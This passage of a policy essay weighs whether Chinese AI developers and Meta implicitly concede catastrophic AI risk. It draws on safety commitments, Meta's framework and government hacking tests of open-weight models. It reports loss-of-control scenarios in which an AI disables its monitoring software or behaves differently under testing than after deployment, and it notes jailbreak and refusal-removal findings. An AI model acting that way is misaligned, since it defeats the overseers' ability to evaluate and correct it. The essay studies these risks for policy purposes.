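None of this establishes what the founders of Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax, another leading developer, personally believe, since a product announcement or a scientist's remark at a conference is weak evidence about the person in charge. However, Semafor reports that DeepSeek hopes to become a "driving force" in developing artificial general intelligence, which it describes as AI that exceeds human capabilities, and that Zhipu also plans to spend money on this goal. These two companies could still think such an AI would be safe, but they seem unlikely to dismiss the risk on the grounds that nobody will build one.

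### The reaction to the American calls for a slowdown

Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. NDTV Profit, relaying a report in Nikkei Asia, took this as a sign that Chinese firms had little interest in his argument. But the releases are limited evidence of what the firms thought of Amodei's essay, because developers usually start work on a model months before releasing it. OpenAI endorsed the call for a slowdown even though it had released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

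The most direct reply from inside a Chinese firm came from an engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models. He rejected the idea of slowing down because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Someone who thought AI extremely dangerous could make the same complaint about price and access. NDTV Profit does not name the engineer, and his opinion alone does not make DeepSeek a dissenting developer.

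He has a point about affordability. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that, under pressure from Chinese competitors, OpenAI was to cut the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80% and Anthropic had dropped plans to make another model more expensive. If Chinese firms slowed down, their American rivals would probably feel less of this pressure. But a low price is only a benefit if the product is safe enough to use, and it makes matters worse if the product helps people make biological weapons.

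Chinese firms have other reasons to distrust the people issuing the warning. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown, and also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger action against distillation. Unlike Zuckerberg, a Chinese executive who publicly agreed with the essay would have seemed to support measures against his own company.

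State media made the accusation of self-interest much more forcefully than any developer. In its investigation *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Communist Party newspaper Global Times concluded that the executives' ulterior motive was to keep their dominance of the market. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the executives wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while smaller ones would struggle. The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's planned share sale.

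Liu Dian's point about costs would matter even if the American executives were sincere. The claim about motives is weaker, because a company can profit from a true warning. Based on that claim, Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, predicted that "No company will actually slow down", but OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have since done so.

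These attacks on those giving the warnings did not include a denial of the danger. In its investigation, the Global Times acknowledged that there were legitimate safety concerns about AI. In a separate commentary, the newspaper treated loss of control as a risk, arguing that excluding China from AI innovation would markedly increase it, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

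### What officials and scientists say

China's government similarly combined distrust with concern. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. The day before, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an article about AI in which he accused some countries of using national security as an excuse to keep advanced technology from others, as The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports. He also called in the article for faster work on systems to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin’den yapay zekada yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt*.

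Official concern about losing control of AI predates this dispute. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models in a framework that China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. Two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, also co-wrote the 2023 paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and others. But neither the standards body nor these scientists can concede anything on behalf of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

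A Chinese company can also raise such worries in state media, at least if it is careful about whom it blames. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety firm that tests models but does not develop them, told Global Times that AI might take part in building its own successors (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, thought that supervision might then have to extend to the development process. Amodei gave the same possibility, recursive self-improvement, as his first reason for slowing down.

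It may be more delicate for a company to say that models are too dangerous to publish. Xi Jinping strongly endorsed openness in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion among analysts of Chinese technology, Aqib Zakaria suspected that some developers wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to. His colleague Irene Zhang was less sure, because she did not think Xi had explicitly called closed models bad. Lily Ottinger had heard Chinese researchers say that openness was in their blood, but also mentioned the fear of a crackdown like the one on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder.

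If Zakaria is right, a Chinese firm could admit that its models were dangerous but would find it awkward to conclude that it should keep them private. DeepSeek seems to have designed its policy to avoid this problem, since the policy reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights while setting out when to withhold them. But Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship only a few months after the speech, so Xi's preference was evidently not a ban.

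### What silence can show

In the statements above, no Chinese developer or employee of one denies that AI could cause a catastrophe. The engineer at DeepSeek rejected a remedy proposed by companies he did not trust. The claim that Chinese developers "dismiss" the risk is therefore based mostly on what they have not said.

Silence is evidence of a firm's beliefs only if a worried firm would be more likely to speak than an unworried one. If nine out of ten worried founders would keep quiet, and so would nine out of ten unworried ones, an outsider could not infer from a founder's silence which kind he was. It is plausible that both kinds have similar reasons to keep quiet in China. A worried founder might not want to alarm investors while raising money, as DeepSeek and Moonshot were doing that autumn, or to appear to side with Anthropic. An unworried founder would have little to gain from calling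 the danger imaginary while officials were drafting safety rules.

A company's silence can be a misleading sign of what it believes. When Fangcun published tests of one of DeepSeek's models in the autumn, DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Its new policy in December suggests that it was not indifferent. The policy is better evidence of DeepSeek's beliefs because it could stop the company from publishing its best models, and DeepSeek built its following by publishing models. The draft export controls weaken that evidence somewhat, since they gave DeepSeek a second reason to adopt such a policy.

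Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* reports that the researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and that only nine had one by launch. For 813 models, they found no safety disclosure at all. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they include years when few models could do much damage and count minor releases the same as flagships. The companies may also have tested their models privately.

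Even so, unpublished results matter for a burden of proof. A founder can show a regulator that his model is safe without sharing his views on extinction. If his company has tested the model privately, it could meet part of the burden by handing over the results. If it has no results or will not share them, a regulator applying the rule would have to refuse permission, whatever the founder believed.

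## What dissenting firms have signed and published

Meta, Nvidia and three Chinese developers have promised in writing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its severe risks below certain thresholds. That promise is stronger than almost anything their leaders have said in the debate over a slowdown. Each company made it on its own behalf, so an advocate of a burden of proof can cite it against Meta without showing that Amodei speaks for Meta.

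### The promises made at Seoul

The promise is part of the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The commitments had 16 signatories at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (Z.ai) of China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the absence of other Chinese developers a substantial limitation. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025.

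Every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France that February. In these frameworks, the companies would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how they had chosen them. They would assess each frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would develop and deploy models "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep risks that low.

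This is close to a burden-shifting rule, because a company that cannot conclude that the remaining risk is low enough is supposed to hold back. But the words "they assess" mean that the company makes this judgment itself. Governments may advise on the thresholds, again "as appropriate", and companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. Wasil and colleagues want a regulator to set the limits and judge the evidence, whereas a Seoul signatory does both itself.

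The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer a few months behind the leaders could say that the commitments don't apply to its models. And signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

Not all the signatories did what they had promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy in December 2025, including Meta, Nvidia and xAI but no Chinese company. An earlier edition (METR, 2025) mentioned that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. That leaves six of the 20 signatories without either kind of document ten months after the deadline: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax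 had signed only days before the deadline, but so had Nvidia, which did publish a policy.

A signature is a poor guide to what a company will publish. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but its December 2026 policy contains much of what the signatories agreed to do.

### The outcomes Meta plans for

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards to the abilities a model would need to bring them about. It considers an outcome only if Meta can simulate a plausible chain of causes leading to it, the harm would be devastating and large-scale, nobody could achieve the same thing today without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses other policies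 to deal with harms that build up slowly.

The outcomes that pass these tests belong to three areas:

- In cybersecurity, Meta lists cheaper or easier attacks that cause mass casualties or significant financial loss, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale.
- In chemistry and biology, it lists the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled people, and the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.
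- Under loss of control, it lists losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor the system once it is running.

Meta left loss of control out of the 2025 version of its framework, but now defines it as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and having no feasible way to regain that power. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system disables the software that monitors it to pursue its objectives. In another, a system's behaviour during tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour afterwards. Meta assumes in a footnote that such a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, because it considers it unrealistic to expect the system to always perform as intended.

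Zuckerberg sounds different in interviews. He told the *Financial Times* in October that he was much closer to seeing AI as a technology that "can be engineered with normal guardrails" than to "the anthropomorphic vision of AI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. This view is consistent with approving of the framework, since engineers can build a guardrail against a machine that cheats on its tests, though few other industries have to check whether a product can detect that it is being tested.

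### What Meta promises at each threshold

For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are sequences of events that could lead to that outcome. Before adding safeguards, Meta rates a model by how much it could contribute to any of these scenarios. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is an essential controlling factor.

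| Risk level | When a model reaches it | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Meta may deploy it |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Meta will deploy it only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and no safeguard would work in the planned setting | Meta will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; the condition for deployment is the same as for high |

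Meta changed these promises in April 2026. In the previous version, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and the risk could not be mitigated. According to the change log, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release", the old measure for high-risk models, became "Deploy with mitigations". But Meta also made the upper levels easier to reach. A model used to count as high or critical mainly if it uniquely enabled a scenario, and now it usually counts if it substantially contributes to one.

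More models should therefore need safeguards than before, though Meta no longer says outright that it will stop. The result could be the same, since a model for which no safeguard works would fail the condition for continuing. But a company under commercial pressure will find it easier to argue that a risk is "acceptable" than to explain why it has not stopped. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta is firmer and requires safeguards to bring a critical model's risk down to moderate or lower before development continues. It would help if the table of promises used the same words.

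Meta also counts doubt against a model in some places, much as unfinished trials count against a new drug. It begins its cybersecurity tests with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and does not deploy it in that setting until Meta finishes harder tests.

The evidence Meta then requires of itself can be undemanding. Its example is BioTIER, a set of test questions about information that could help someone develop biological weapons. A system should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. When testers use a typical range of attacks to get round its safeguards, the threshold drops to 40%, so the safeguards could fail on 60% of the questions and the system would still meet the example standard. Meta says it may raise the figure for more capable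 models and will also look at other evidence, but an outside regulator might want a better reason for choosing 40%.

Either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the Chief AI Officer supervises, decides whether to deploy. The April framework gives the board of directors only general oversight. In August, Zuckerberg pledged to give the independent directors a say over releases. This could make a difference, because if the directors thought 40% too low, they could refuse to approve it. However, Zuckerberg did not say whether they could block a release that failed their review.

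### What Meta reports about its own models

Meta has used this framework to assess its recent models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had likely reached the "high risk" level before the company applied safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that the company could not rule out that level for a later version, in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta also could not rule out that level for chemical and biological misuse of Muse Wonder, the stronger model it released in October. With safeguards in place, Meta rated Muse Wonder's remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas.

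Meta defines a high-risk model as one whose deployment could be a material factor in a catastrophe. The company has therefore said that its own products might, without safeguards, help somebody cause one. This is a concession in the sense used here, and it fits the argument from warnings better than the 2023 extinction statement does, because it concerns the company's own models. Saying that it "cannot rule out" this outcome is much weaker than saying that it would happen, and Meta believes that its safeguards work. But Amodei also says that careful developers can make the danger small, so Meta and Anthropic differ less in their documents than in their public arguments.

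The reports are also hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg wrote about biological risk in August. He proposed adjusting the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. But before release, and without waiting for such examples, Meta's staff tested the model, found that it might be dangerous, and trained it to refuse certain requests. Their approach is more sensible, and it is roughly what advocates of a burden of proof would ask of every developer.

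Meta's framework will be harder to satisfy for open-weight releases. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and Meta says it accounts for this when it tests a model for open release. Axios reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. If that version is about as capable as Muse Spark 1.1, Meta needs evidence under its own rules either that the safeguards survive retraining or that it has removed the dangerous abilities. Muse Wonder avoids the problem because Meta sells access to it and keeps the weights.

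### What Chinese developers have signed

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a government research institute. They included Baidu, Huawei and, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promise to set up teams to manage safety and risk, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support safety research.

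AI Frontiers notes that these commitments closely mirror the ones made at Seoul, but there seems to be an important difference. The alliance and several research bodies presented an expanded version in Shanghai in July 2025, and IT之家 reported that it added promises to guard against the risks of frontier AI and to cooperate with other countries on safety. If the promise about frontier risks was new, the companies had not made it in December 2024. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's signatures on the earlier text show that they accept testing and transparency as part of their job, but not that they expect a catastrophe or would hold back a model to avoid one.

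The research institute behind the alliance also planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and on tests to verify what they do, which the Seoul commitments don't provide for. Verification would be valuable because SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results suggests that Chinese companies are not very transparent. But that count begins in 2021, so many of the models in it are older than the promise.

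Here is how the companies discussed so far compare.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Own frontier safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed in May 2024 | First published in February 2025, revised in April 2026 |
| Nvidia | Signed in February 2025 | Published by December 2025 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed in May 2024 | None in METR's count of December 2025 |
| MiniMax | Signed in February 2025 | None in METR's count |
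| DeepSeek | Did not sign; signed the Chinese commitments | Published in December 2026 |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Did not sign; signed the Chinese commitments | None in METR's count |
| Moonshot and Xiaomi | Did not sign | None in METR's count |

Moonshot and Xiaomi have signed and published the least. Moonshot's October promise about hacking ability was one sentence in a product announcement, not a policy. An advocate who wants to hold these two companies to a burden of proof will have to rely on evidence about their models. Z.ai and MiniMax, by contrast, have accepted a duty to publish thresholds. If they still have not published them, an advocate can fairly ask why without claiming that AI is dangerous.

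### What a published threshold concedes

A developer that publishes a threshold for catastrophic misuse has conceded that such misuse is possible enough to plan for, but it has not given a probability. Meta requires only a plausible chain of causes for the outcomes on its list, and adds that these outcomes need not reflect what its models can do now. It also mentions how widely experts disagree about the future of AI. Someone could sign Meta's framework whether they put the chance of an engineered pandemic at one in a million or one in ten.

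The cost of a plan is better evidence of how worried a company is than the fact that the plan exists. If a safeguard costs $50 million and its only purpose is to prevent a disaster that would cost the company $50 billion, buying it makes financial sense only if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least one in a thousand. An outsider who knew both figures could work out roughly how worried the company must be. In reality, safeguards also reassure customers and legislators, so a company that spends a lot on them may be less worried than this calculation suggests.

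Meta and DeepSeek both plan for loss of control in writing, so they can no longer dismiss an AI system that escapes human direction as science fiction. A company that had set a threshold only for misuse could still do so, since it might believe that terrorists could misuse its model without believing that the model could escape human control.

Publishing a threshold also falls short of accepting the burden of proof. Meta promises to "demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient and to publish a report on each frontier release. It therefore accepts a duty to produce evidence, but not a duty to persuade anyone, and the model stays on sale even if readers find the report unconvincing. Meta has also reserved the right to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, whereas affirmative safety would require a developer to keep the risks below a fixed limit however useful the model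 was.

### Pressure, boilerplate and conduct

A plausible objection is that these documents show very little about what companies believe, because companies sign things when governments ask them to. Two governments were hosting the Seoul summit, and a company that refused to sign would have had to explain why it opposed safety. The objection is stronger for the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Meta and Nvidia signed it alongside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Because the president asked companies to sign and there is no penalty for breaking the promise, a signature is almost no evidence of a company's beliefs.

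Law creates pressure too. Since 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so Meta's April version is less voluntary than its 2025 one. But pressure does not explain everything. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which shows that it can turn down a government's request. It also had considerable freedom in choosing its thresholds, and could have avoided the publicity by setting them high enough that Muse Spark fell well below them.

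A related complaint is that lawyers write this sort of text to protect the company. That is a good reason to be careful with the warnings listed companies give investors. Shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a risk that later happens, while mentioning one more risk has almost no downside. A sentence about dangerous AI in an annual report or prospectus could therefore come from an executive who is terrified or from one who has never thought about it. The same goes for a conceding developer, so any such sentence from Anthropic gives it little support.

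Meta's framework is harder to dismiss as boilerplate because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. So far the comparison is fairly favourable. Meta tested its models in the areas it had named, reported unflattering results, and released the models with safeguards. Its delay of the Muse agent also counts in its favour, if safety was the reason. Its record on reporting is more mixed. Meta promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" of each frontier model, but according to Help Net Security, it released Muse Wonder with a model card and said the full report would be available soon. A delay of a few days would hardly matter, but if it lasted months, customers would be using the model before anyone outside could examine the case for its safety.

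Budgets are harder to check. Meta says its Director of Alignment and Risk will have sufficient people, money and computing power, but does not say how much. Zuckerberg has made one claim about resources that an auditor could test. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he said in September that Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving users rather than advancing its internal systems, a split he considers safer, and suggested that other laboratories could give similar guarantees. If Meta let an auditor measure that share every quarter, people who distrust its safety statements would have better evidence to judge by.

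## Whether dissenting firms' models show the same dangers

The best Chinese open-weight models can do much of what the leading American models could do about four to eight months earlier, according to independent tests from 2026. The evidence is strongest for hacking and thin for most other dangers. Such tests matter for a burden of proof because a regulator can use them without knowing what a developer's leaders believe. This helps with a company like Moonshot, which has signed and published very little about catastrophic risk.

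Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so if one firm's model learns to find flaws in software, a rival's model can probably learn to do so too. But each firm can change its training in ways that affect this ability. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), whereas Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One firm's report of a dangerous ability is therefore a good reason to test its rivals' models, but it cannot replace those tests.

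### How far behind the rivals are

The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is a government body that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of problems) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from the marking of exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each problem *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

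pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a problem that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

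DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. If a rule let developers choose their own tests, they would probably all report flattering results.

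Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a shorter lag in May 2026. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May with earlier leading models. The average lag was four months. This test was generous to open-weight models, because Epoch counted one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thought the true gap might be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

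These studies compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models with closed ones, rather than dissenting firms with conceding firms. Meta, for example, is American and kept the weights of Muse Spark private. In Epoch's data, Muse Spark scored 155.1 on its release in April, almost the same as the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. The uncertainty is several points either way, but Meta seems to trail by less than the Chinese firms do. It therefore has a weaker basis than they do for arguing that its models are too weak to matter, and it does not argue this in its own reports on Muse Spark.

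### What the hacking tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test, one of which gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with little security experience, and the hardest call for more than ten years in the field. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a model from five months earlier.

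The other kind of test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes Z.ai's model, and DeepSeek's was probably further behind on long attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests.

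AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies also gave it 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading models achieved the most serious kind of result on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

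The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. This is a real danger, but far less severe than mass death. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run hospital or power company should be harder to attack.

Results for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, are harder to reconcile. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, close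 to the 14% for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos.

In a third test, two Chinese models matched or beat the five models tested from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in newly built web applications, which no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The models worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, which may have made up for weaknesses in planning that a long attack would expose.

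Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may also come from memory. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular tested the model on finding flaws in open-source code, and found that code the model remembered had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. The model may do much worse on a company's private software.

The table lists estimates of the lag. For CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the lag in months is based on the release dates of the models CAISI judged to be similar.

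| Tester and date (2026) | Model | Abilities compared | Lag behind leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains together | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight model on each day | General index | 4 months on average; 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), July | GLM-5.2 | Overall; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
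| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI's parent agency, in The Straits Times, by October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### When a duty would reach a rival

Suppose a firm that concedes the danger releases a model and reports that the model can carry out a long attack on a company's network unaided. Suppose also that the law places a duty on any developer whose model is measured to have that ability. The first firm owes the duty at once. A rival that trails by 4 to 7 months owes it when its own model reaches the same level, even if its leaders still call the danger imaginary.

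Those months are counted from the first firm's release to the rival's. If the first firm had used its model internally for two months before release and reported the ability at the start, the rival's release would come six to nine months after that report. A duty that also covered training would apply to the rival sooner, because its model would acquire the ability before its release.

The events of 2026 roughly fit this example. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed came in April, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put the first comparable open-weight model between August and November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. If it was about four months behind, as the U.S. estimated, it had roughly caught up with the April models. Epoch's estimate of six or seven months would mean it had only caught up with models from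 the beginning of the year, before the jump. A duty set at the level of Mythos Preview would have applied to Z.ai in August on the first estimate and later on the second. Legislators would need to specify the test as well as the level, or the firm and the regulator could each pick the estimate that suited them.

AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that spring's jumps. The 4 and the 7 come from two kinds of test on one model, so the range isn't a margin of error. AISI had chosen the models most likely to lead the open-weight field, so a weaker rival might take much longer to catch up, or never do so. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

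AISI also said that nobody can infer other abilities from these results. A firm that trails by five months in hacking might trail by two or 15 in designing a virus, and a regulator worried about engineered pandemics would have to test virus design separately. CAISI has asked Chinese models sensitive questions about biology, but it measured how readily and fully they answered, not whether the answers were right.

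If a duty depends on a model's measured ability, someone also has to measure that ability in time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Moonshot went on to publish the weights, according to TechInformed. A burden-shifting rule would have required it to satisfy someone first that the release was acceptably safe, but no such rule applied.

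AISI and CAISI published their results within a week of Kimi K3's release, which was quick by past standards. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. That delay would have favoured DeepSeek if the regulator had borne the burden of proof, whereas placing the burden on DeepSeek would have given the company a strong reason to supply its own test results.

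### Why equal ability can mean unequal risk

Two models with the same score can pose very different risks in practice. In these comparisons, the testers ran the American models without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI get a more restricted product, and the company can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls, and AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

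Even with their safeguards in place, the Chinese models refused few requests in the hacking tests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exercises in turning a software flaw into a working attack, and it refused none of them. It did refuse most openly malicious requests. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI also tried publicly known attacks meant to hijack GLM-5.2 and turn it against its user, and none worked.

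Price matters too, because an attacker who can afford only a few attempts with one model may be able to afford hundreds with another. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at its network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was also the weakest of these, but an attacker may not mind if most attempts fail.

All this suggests that an open-weight model can be riskier than a closed one of equal ability. The lag reduces this risk, because by the time the open-weight model appears, companies have had some months to repair their systems with help from the stronger closed models. This helps only if they use the time. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were published but before users received them.

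Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the attack on it. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to a model's weights. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, finds this overstated. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

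Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, while Delangue's is stronger for companies like his own that employ good engineers. Who is right overall depends on how many potential victims are like hospitals, and testing a model cannot show that. Z.ai seems to accept part of the worry. It delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once they were released.

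### Misuse and loss of control

Evidence about the misuse of one firm's models applies fairly well to another's. Misuse requires a capable model and a person with bad intentions, and such people can use any firm's product. If Anthropic shows that one of its models can help a criminal break into a network, a similarly capable DeepSeek model probably can too.

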